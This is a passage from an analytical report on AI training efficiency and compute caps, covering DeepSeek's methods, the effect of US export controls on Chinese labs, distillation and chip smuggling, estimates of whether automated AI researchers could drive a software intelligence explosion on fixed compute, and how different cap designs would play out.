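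V4.1-Flash then roughly matched V4-Pro before post-training with about 45% of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 2.2×, according to DeepSeek's own tests. The company partly credits better training data. It had explored using existing models to improve that data, so some of the gain may depend on compute it had already spent on those models.

Several changes in these models should reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. DeepSeek replaced AdamW with Muon for most parameters because models learned faster with Muon. Earlier tests found gains of 1.1× to 1.4× for the family of newer optimisers that includes Muon. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek applied Muon separately to each attention head, and it cites Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as further evidence that this helps. V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, from which it retrieves information about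 sequences of two to four tokens with very little arithmetic.

Compressed attention mainly reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, at a ratio of four to one in some layers. In those layers, the model attends only to the merged entries most relevant to each new token. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per generated token as V3.2 and a tenth as much cache.

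This can save training compute too, if the training texts are long. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, where attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, took only about 28 billion of the 250 billion FLOP per token. It began pre-training V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens. At that length, V3's form of attention would have needed about 450 billion FLOP per token, twice as much as all V3's other operations combined.

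Other changes in V4.1-Flash don't reduce the compute needed for pre-training. When the model processes a prompt, it runs nearly all the tokens through only the first half of its layers, which uses 8 billion parameters per token instead of 16 billion. In pre-training, every token must go through both halves, because the model learns by predicting what comes next. Sharing cache entries between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers reduces the main cache to 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3's. V4 also stores most experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, but this doesn't increase the peak speed of current chips.

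DeepSeek has also kept working on communication. V4 divides experts into small groups, so that a chip can start on one group while data for the next is arriving. In tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference in general use 1.5 to 1.73 times faster. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that developers had used Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model, although Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), DeepSeek released versions of much of its low-level software for Huawei's chips in September.

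### Which techniques would help under a cap?

Several of these techniques, like FlashAttention, would help under a hardware cap but not under a cap on training FLOP.

| Technique | Saves training FLOP? | Speeds up training on the same chips? | Makes the model cheaper to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes, a lot | Yes | Yes, but it needs memory for all the experts |
| Better balancing of experts | Somewhat | Yes | Little effect |
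| Predicting an extra token | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes, it can speed up generation |
| Muon | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | No | Yes | Yes |
| DualPipe and the four-server limit | No | Yes | Little effect |
| Latent attention | Little or none | Little effect | Yes, through a smaller cache |
| Compressed attention | Yes, on long texts | Yes, on long texts | Yes |
| Reading prompts with half the layers | No | No | Yes |
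| Sharing cache entries and storing them in 4 bits | Little or none | Little effect | Yes |

How much compute some of these techniques save could depend on how a cap counts it. When DeepSeek compares the compute needed to run its models, it counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. If a regulator did the same, 8-bit arithmetic would save up to half of a developer's allowance. If a cap counted the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning, techniques that reduce the operations needed for generation would also save training compute, but a smaller cache would still save only memory.

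## Did export controls cause China's efficiency gains?

Export controls probably caused some of China's efficiency gains, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused most of them. Scarce chips gave Chinese developers a good reason to economise, and DeepSeek did some of its engineering specifically to work around the H800's slow connections between chips. But the biggest saving came from mixture-of-experts models, which built on a technique that Google researchers had applied to language models in 2017. Chinese labs could also train on the outputs of American models, rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones.

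### The claim that scarcity bred a stronger rival

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, of the newsletter Exponential View, tried to quantify the effect in *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competition*. They joined a group that spent a week visiting 14 AI and robotics companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. At every meeting, the labs said they didn't have enough compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Azhar and Petrovic compare the labs with Toyota, which had little capital and expensive steel, and developed a way of making cars that Detroit couldn't match on cost. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) is a slightly abridged Chinese translation of the article.

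According to a World Economic Forum article (2025), the controls widened the compute gap but also prompted "a burst of improvisation and efficiency innovation". Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) that Chinese labs found a form of attention that needs less compute because they had less of it, while American labs at first just used more. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls say such controls would help China become self-reliant sooner. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument.

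The claim is that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient, and that this made them stronger rivals than they would have been with more chips. The second part is true only if the extra efficiency outweighs the lost compute.

### Induced innovation

Economists call the first part induced innovation. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes expensive relative to others, firms put more effort into inventions that use less of it. Farming is a standard example. The United States had plenty of land but few workers, so its inventors concentrated on machinery, while Japan was short of land and developed crops that yielded more per hectare.

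The theory is about the direction of research and doesn't imply that scarcity produces more progress overall. In AI, scarce compute also hinders the research itself, because experiments need compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. At that rate, a lab with an eighth of its rivals' experiment compute would have about 2.3 times less research effort. To keep up in efficiency, it would have to save more than twice as much compute per unit of effort as they do.

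Labs also economise on whatever they are short of. DeepSeek responded to the H800's slow connections between chips by avoiding a common technique that splits single multiplications across several chips. This is among the clearest examples of induced innovation in DeepSeek's work, but it reduced the need for fast connections, not the number of operations. Most of the reduction in operations came from mixture-of-experts designs, which would have been just as useful to a lab with plenty of H100s.

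### Are Chinese labs 4 to 7 times more efficient?

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as simple scaling laws predict. By their count, China had about an eighth as much AI compute as the United States by early 2026, roughly what the United States had two years earlier. They assume that half of China's compute serves customers, which puts the compute available for training at the American level of mid-2023, yet Chinese models were only six to eight months behind American ones.

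These figures reproduce the estimate fairly closely. If American compute grew eightfold in two years, it grew about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a compute lag of two years is a factor of 8, a compute lag of two and a half years is a factor of about 13.5, and a capability lag of eight months is a factor of 2. Dividing each compute factor by the capability factor gives 4 and 6.7.

The calculation doesn't account for improvements in training methods over time. An American lab that rebuilt its own eight-month-old model would also need less compute than it did the first time, about half as much if efficiency grows 3× a year. Part of the apparent Chinese advantage therefore comes from eight months of ordinary progress. The table removes that part to compare Chinese and American labs at the same date.

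| Efficiency growth per year | Chinese efficiency relative to American labs |
|---|---|
| None, as the estimate assumes | 4–6.7× |
| 2× | 2.5–4.2× |
| 3× | 1.9–3.2× |
| 10× | 0.9–1.4× |

The advantage almost disappears at 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess for training as a whole. The true figure could also be higher than the table suggests, because more developers share China's compute than share America's. A leading Chinese lab may therefore have well under an eighth as much compute as its American rival. Epoch AI uses a gap of about tenfold between individual companies. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the gap at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

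Even a correct figure would include whatever Chinese labs gained from American models, as well as the quality of their own methods. Any uncounted chips would also make the labs look more efficient than they were.

### China without the controls

Chinese labs would probably have been short of compute even without export controls. By Azhar and Petrovic's figures, Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion, 23 times as much. Azhar and Petrovic consider the chip controls the more important constraint, and the controls may themselves have discouraged investors. But a start-up with so much less money has to economise even if it can buy any chip. Price competition also gives Chinese labs a strong reason to make models cheaper to run. War on the Rocks describes price wars that have destroyed margins across the industry.

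American labs were also trying to save compute, although they faced no export controls. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the China researcher Kyle Chan said American labs and chipmakers were also working on 4-bit arithmetic. But he considered efficiency much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity". Small budgets can also push American developers towards efficiency. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation accounts for some of that saving.

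The timing doesn't fit the claim especially well either. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024 and that December released V3, which it had trained on H800s. By Azhar and Petrovic's figures, the American lead in compute grew from about threefold in 2023 to eightfold in early 2026, so DeepSeek developed its best-known methods before the shortage became as severe as it is now. By then, however, it could no longer legally buy H800s, and it may have been preparing for a worse shortage.

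Epoch AI suggests that scarce compute could encourage innovation, because a lab with small training runs loses less when an experiment fails and can try unusual methods. A lab planning an enormous run may prefer proven ones. But richer labs can test more ideas and hire more of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models. It thinks labs with little compute probably innovate more slowly than their richer rivals.

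The claim that controls made China a stronger rival is harder still to support. If they caused the whole change from a threefold to an eightfold compute gap, Chinese labs lost a factor of about 2.7 in compute relative to American ones. They would have gained overall only if the controls had also made them more than 2.7 times as efficient. If efficiency grows 3× a year, their whole efficiency advantage is between 1.9× and 3.2×, so the controls would have to explain nearly all of it. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) contradicts Azhar and Petrovic, concluding that the restrictions gave the United States a commanding lead in key areas, though perhaps not a lasting one.

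### Learning from American models

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models through distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, some sent via resellers that hid their origin, and that DeepSeek used the results to train V3 and R1. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

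Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use. They also say that distillation made the companies' models much faster and cheaper to develop. Analysts who spoke to Osmonbekov said more efficient methods were also part of the explanation.

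Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which was probably ample, since about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the gain on a mathematics test was equivalent to a more than hundredfold saving in pre-training compute, but the gain on graduate-level science was equivalent to only a several-fold saving. Epoch AI's tentative guess is that distillation saves several-fold but less than tenfold across a broad range of abilities, which could account for the entire advantage of 1.9× to 3.2×.

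Distillation does not fully explain the efficiency gains, though. Before post-training, V3 predicted text about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, with about a tenth of the training compute. Outputs from American models may have improved V3's training data, but they can't reduce the number of parameters a model uses on each token. Distillation better explains how Chinese labs caught up so quickly in reasoning, though even there Epoch AI expects them to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

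The controls may also have encouraged distillation, because copying an ability takes less compute than developing it. But a lab can't use distillation to get ahead of the models it copies.

### Stockpiles, rented chips and smuggling

Chinese developers have had more compute than a strict embargo would have allowed. High-Flyer, the company that created DeepSeek, stockpiled A100s before the controls began, and the World Economic Forum article says several Chinese firms had built up tens of thousands of these chips. Others rented chips in data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. The US government has also loosened the rules at times. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 it announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China.

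Smuggling seems to have added a great deal to China's supply of AI chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At 1 kilowatt per H100, that is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, though the conversion is rough because newer Nvidia chips use more power and do more work. By comparison, Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its newest AI chip in 2026, each roughly comparable to an H100.

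Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan records to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first ships them, so the difference suggests that many servers travel through other countries. Many of these are ordinary servers, which companies may legally sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many others contain AI chips, because servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each.

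If twice as many chips were in use as Azhar and Petrovic counted, their estimate of Chinese efficiency would fall by half. Their count already includes the data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, so any undercount would have to come from other chips, such as smuggled ones.

The United States is now trying to close the rental route with a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days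 to get one. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A company could stay below this limit and still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months, if its chips were as productive as DeepSeek's H800s. Nanos and colleagues say that under the rule, Chinese companies can also still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

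### Open publication and talent

Chinese labs learn a lot from one another. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that publishing models and code lets them innovate close to the frontier despite having little compute. Latent attention spread from DeepSeek to Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group in a year or two. When one lab publishes a method that works, the others can skip many of the experiments that led to it, which matters more when each has few chips. American labs can read the same papers, however, so openness explains how so many Chinese labs stay competitive better than it explains any advantage over American ones.

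China also had a large research community before the controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who leads Moonshot, were teacher and student more than a decade ago, according to To Vima. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* concludes that theft and distillation can't explain most Chinese progress. The number of researchers is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right, because good researchers also get more out of distillation.

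### The size of the gap

The best Chinese models appear to be a few months to nine months behind the best public American ones. DeepSeek estimated a gap of three to six months for its V4-Pro model, while CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, estimated eight months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months.

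Some comparisons make the gap look smaller. On Arena, where people choose between answers from two models without knowing which is which, the American lead fell from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). People prefer the stronger model about 85% of the time when it leads by 300 points, and about 56% when it leads by 39. Many everyday questions don't require the best model, so this measure may miss differences on hard tasks. Moonshot's own published results show Kimi K3, announced in July, beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

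It's not clear that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. Epoch AI found in April that the gap had stayed fairly steady on a scale combining many benchmarks, although Tang Jie said it might be growing. A change from eight months to nine would be well within the uncertainty of these estimates. But if American progress has sped up, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a steady lag in months means a growing difference in capability. Public tests also leave out any stronger models that companies use only internally.

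The compute gap will probably widen soon. If the US strictly enforces its export controls, Rhodium Group expects the American lead to double from 6× to 12× in 2027. By 2030, the lead would be between 5× and 17×, depending mostly on how many chips China can make. Under a more permissive policy, the lead would peak at 7× in 2027 and fall to between 3× and 5× by 2030.

DeepSeek is already rationing its service. In November, it reportedly cut off long conversations and capped daily use for people who don't pay, in order to save computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). DeepSeek and other labs also told Azhar and Petrovic that they didn't have enough compute. If scarcity were making these labs stronger overall, they would have less reason to complain about it.

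### What changes when everyone is capped

China's experience is useful evidence about a cap that applies to only some developers. Chinese labs had about an eighth of the compute or less and stayed within a year of the frontier, although their compute alone would have put them at least two years behind. A country that capped only its own developers could expect them to keep up in much the same way, provided they could still learn from foreign models.

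Under a universal cap, no lab would be far ahead for the others to learn from. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1, but DeepSeek knew that the approach worked before it spent most of that compute. If every lab were capped, one of them would have to discover such an approach first. Labs could still distill models trained before the cap, but that would mostly just help them catch up with those models.

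In other ways, a universal cap could produce more efficiency than the export controls did. It would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same reason to economise as Chinese labs, and they have more researchers and money than any Chinese start-up. If the cap applied only to single training runs, they would also keep their experiment compute, which Chinese labs have lacked. And a cap on FLOP would reward methods that use fewer operations, while the controls also rewarded ways to work around slow connections between chips.

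The best Chinese evidence for progress under a universal cap would be methods that Chinese labs invented without an American model to copy, and that greatly reduced training compute. DeepSeek's best-known invention, latent attention, didn't greatly reduce training compute, and DeepSeek's better way of balancing experts brought only modest gains.

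## Could automated AI researchers keep progress going on fixed compute?

Automated AI researchers would probably improve training efficiency faster on fixed compute than human researchers could. Whether they could make progress accelerate is much less certain, and depends on how far research labour can replace experiments. The main attempt to measure this produced two contradictory results. Reports from AI companies can't settle the question, because those companies' compute has been growing.

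Under a compute freeze, human researchers make slower and slower progress because ideas get harder to find. Automated researchers might avoid this slowdown. If developers find a way to run a model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, which can then look for the next improvement. If this feedback is strong enough to speed up progress on fixed hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. A training cap would then no longer limit progress to the pace of human researchers.

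### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI researchers need half as much compute to run, so the same chips can run two of them. Suppose the next two halvings take 6 and 18 papers. Two researchers need 3 months to write the 6 papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the 18, so progress slows down. If those halvings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite eight months from the start.

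Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. Progress accelerates only if it takes less than twice as much. Economists express this as the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, though it can still be fast for a while. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, so software still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

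In the equation for a compute freeze, r is λ/β. If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, A, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is greater than 1.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's best guess, based on several kinds of software, was 1 to 4. It lowered this to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers got more compute for experiments each year and could look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort and got central estimates above 1 for language models and image recognition. They warn that paper counts miss ideas borrowed from other fields.

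Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, but argues that more efficient AI researchers are not enough. No number of first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher, so AI systems must also do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only humans can do will hold up progress. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the efficiency condition was usually closer to failing. The simulations leave out experiment compute and training compute, so they can't show whether a shortage of either would stop an explosion.

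### Replacing experiments with thought

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and AI then increases its research labour tenfold.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a month, then adds 900 automated researchers. If every result requires one month of a researcher's work and one experiment, the lab still gets 100 results a month, because the extra researchers have no compute for experiments. Researchers and compute are then perfect complements, with an elasticity of substitution of zero. If a month of careful reasoning can instead produce the same result as an experiment, they are perfect substitutes, and the lab's output rises from 200 results a month to 1,100.

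If the elasticity is 1, extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less. For example, if experiments have a weight of two-thirds, ten times more labour raises research effort by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how far extra labour can raise research effort. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

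The table applies this to the earlier freeze example, where λ and β are both 1 and efficiency is growing 3× a year when compute stops growing. It shows the five-year efficiency gain if AI suddenly multiplies research labour, which then grows in proportion to efficiency.

| Research labour at the start | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 1, experiments weighted two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6.5× | 10× |
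| 10 times more | 6.5× | 27× |
| 1,000 times more | 6.5× | 230× |

Without a freeze, the old trend would give 243×. With an elasticity of 1, a lab would therefore need about a thousand times more research labour to make up for five years of frozen compute. This may be achievable. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, though the first systems able to do research might need far more compute per copy.

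If labour could fully replace experiments, efficiency would keep growing 3× a year even without an initial jump in labour. With a tenfold jump, the equation gives a more than 10^23-fold improvement in five years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching its limits, so the equation must fail well before the improvement reaches 10^23.

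Ho and Whitfill estimate that leading labs spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. At an elasticity of 1, this reduces the returns that matter for an explosion to a third of r, which puts all of their central estimates below 1. Their figures for OpenAI's staff, compute and efficiency growth imply an r of just under 1, or about 0.3 after the reduction. If efficiency is growing 10× a year, as Ho later guessed, the reduced figure is about 0.7. Efficiency would have to grow more than 30× a year for it to reach 1.

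### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from what AI companies buy. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies bought much more of it per employee. Research compute per employee rose about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

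Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of a lab's largest models. These models had grown faster than the price of compute had fallen. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. These experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. On this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

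The second measure better reflects the worry that small tests mislead, but the evidence for it is poor. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of full-size experiments a company could run constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

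Under the second measure, the effect of a cap depends on what it limits, a point the paper doesn't make. A cap on single runs stops full-size experiments from getting bigger. A lab that buys more chips can then run more of these experiments, which gives its AI researchers more to work with. A freeze on total compute keeps the number of full-size experiments fixed, so an elasticity near zero would mean that AI researchers could add almost nothing.

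### Working around the bottleneck

Forethought argues that AI researchers could get much more out of a fixed stock of chips. With better algorithms, experiments need less compute. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that level. Researchers could also run smaller tests and extrapolate from them, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties using models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

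Abundant labour would help too. Automated researchers could look for bugs before starting an experiment, choose more carefully which ideas to test, and stop each run as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as prompting or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks).

These workarounds are plausible, especially since the transformer's developers needed so little compute, but some can help only once. If bugs ruin half of a lab's experiments, eliminating the bugs doubles the number of useful experiments but can't increase it further. An explosion requires gains that keep compounding. Experiments that use less compute could provide these, but only if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed capability. If they always need to test ideas on models as large as the best ones, a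 more efficient algorithm improves the models without increasing the number of tests.

Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. Forethought argues that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. With a 30-fold gain, the lab could train for a third of the time and still get 10 times more effective compute. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

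### Larger runs and parallel work

Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that people who model an explosion credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. If much of the progress since 2012 came from using the transformer and the Chinchilla correction at growing scale, the returns to research are lower than they seem. Ho also points out that most estimates of r assume efficiency has grown only 3× a year, which may make them too low. Ho leans against an explosion but puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

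Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In an extreme model of scale dependence, better algorithms help only until their quality, A, equals training compute, T. After that, they do nothing unless T also grows, so under a fixed cap even a huge automated workforce would eventually stop making progress. Real scale dependence is much milder, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers working on fixed compute might find methods that suit small runs.

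Improvements to data may depend less on scale. Ho suggests that AI systems might improve rapidly just by building better reinforcement-learning environments, which are the tasks models practise on and the programs that score them. This is a serious possibility because much of the measured progress in small models came from data, but nobody knows how far it could go.

Even with enough compute, a million AI researchers might not work a thousand times faster than a thousand would. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, often in several rounds. Some steps in AI experiments also have to wait for earlier ones, and AI researchers have to avoid duplicating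 one another's work.

There is therefore a limit to how many researchers can be useful at any given time, though better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise it. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. Trammell expects automation to bring a large initial jump, because AI researchers can share code and results instantly, but says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit would rise after that.

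Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 in labour for each 1% speed-up. This supports the view that current agents use up the easy ideas quickly. It is weak evidence about future agents, since the agents' results come from a single run on one small project.

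Ho and Whitfill think more modelling would add little, and propose experiments instead. For example, an experiment could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would come closer than any existing study to measuring what a total-compute cap does to research. A full test of whether discoveries made at small scale work at the frontier would require frontier-scale compute, so only a few companies could run it.

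### What the labs report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code. In September, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher worked.

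These figures show that AI already supplies a lot of research labour. They do not show how much faster algorithms improve as a result.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which each extra point takes about 15% more training efficiency. If r is 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so this works out to 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is very probably too high, and engineering is only part of research.

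The threshold depends on r, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 by assuming that efficiency and research inputs both grow 3× a year. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. They also think the effect of each point on research has been increasing.

None of this evidence comes from labs with fixed compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. A lab that is increasing both labour and chips would speed up whether the two were substitutes or complements. Most of the speed-up would survive a compute freeze only if they were substitutes.

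### AI researchers need chips too

AI labour is already taking a growing share of research compute. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use among its research staff, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 480 H100s around the clock, but the agents probably use fewer chips because the price of AI services covers more than hardware.

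A cap on single training runs would not restrict the use of compute to run AI researchers. A total-compute cap would make each lab divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments is 1, and experiments have a two-thirds weight, a lab that relied entirely on AI labour would do best to give a third of its research compute to the AI researchers and the rest to experiments.

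A lab with AI researchers would initially be more vulnerable to a cut in total compute than one with human researchers. If a government halved the lab's compute, the lab would have half as many AI researchers and run half as many experiments, so its research effort would fall by 50%. A lab with human researchers would keep its staff, and its research effort would fall by only 37%.

Over time, however, the AI workforce could grow without more chips. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed to run an AI researcher to a third each year, roughly the rate Gundlach's team estimated from falling prices, the same chips could run 243 times as many after five years. Research effort would rise only about sixfold, though, because experiment compute would still be fixed.

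## How does the design of a cap change the result?

The design of a cap largely determines whether improvements take effect while it is in force or accumulate until it ends. If a cap limits the compute in each training run, developers can adopt better methods immediately, so only unused chips accumulate. If it limits capability, developers have to hold back better methods too. Restricting chips or research leaves less to accumulate, but is more burdensome and harder to enforce.

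The table compares simple versions of these designs. As in the earlier overhang example, the cap lasts four years and starts at the size of the largest current runs. Chips and training efficiency would each grow 3× a year without restrictions, and every improvement is scale-invariant.

| What the rules restrict | Rise in effective compute while they hold | Jump when they end |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per run | 81× | 81× |
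| Compute per run, with total compute frozen | 5–10× | Little or none |
| Compute per run, with research slowed tenfold | 1.6× | 81× |
| Use of new methods, while runs keep growing | 81× | Up to 81× |
| Capability | None | Up to 6,561× |

The second row uses the equation for a compute freeze, with β between 0.5 and 1. The last two rows assume that researchers keep finding methods that developers aren't allowed to use fully. Under a capability limit, developers can't benefit from larger runs or better methods until the limit ends, so both factors of 81 take effect at the same time.

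### A low cap with limits on chips and research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines several of these restrictions. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers could pursue it safely, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

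The treaty counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers couldn't fit more operations under the cap by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

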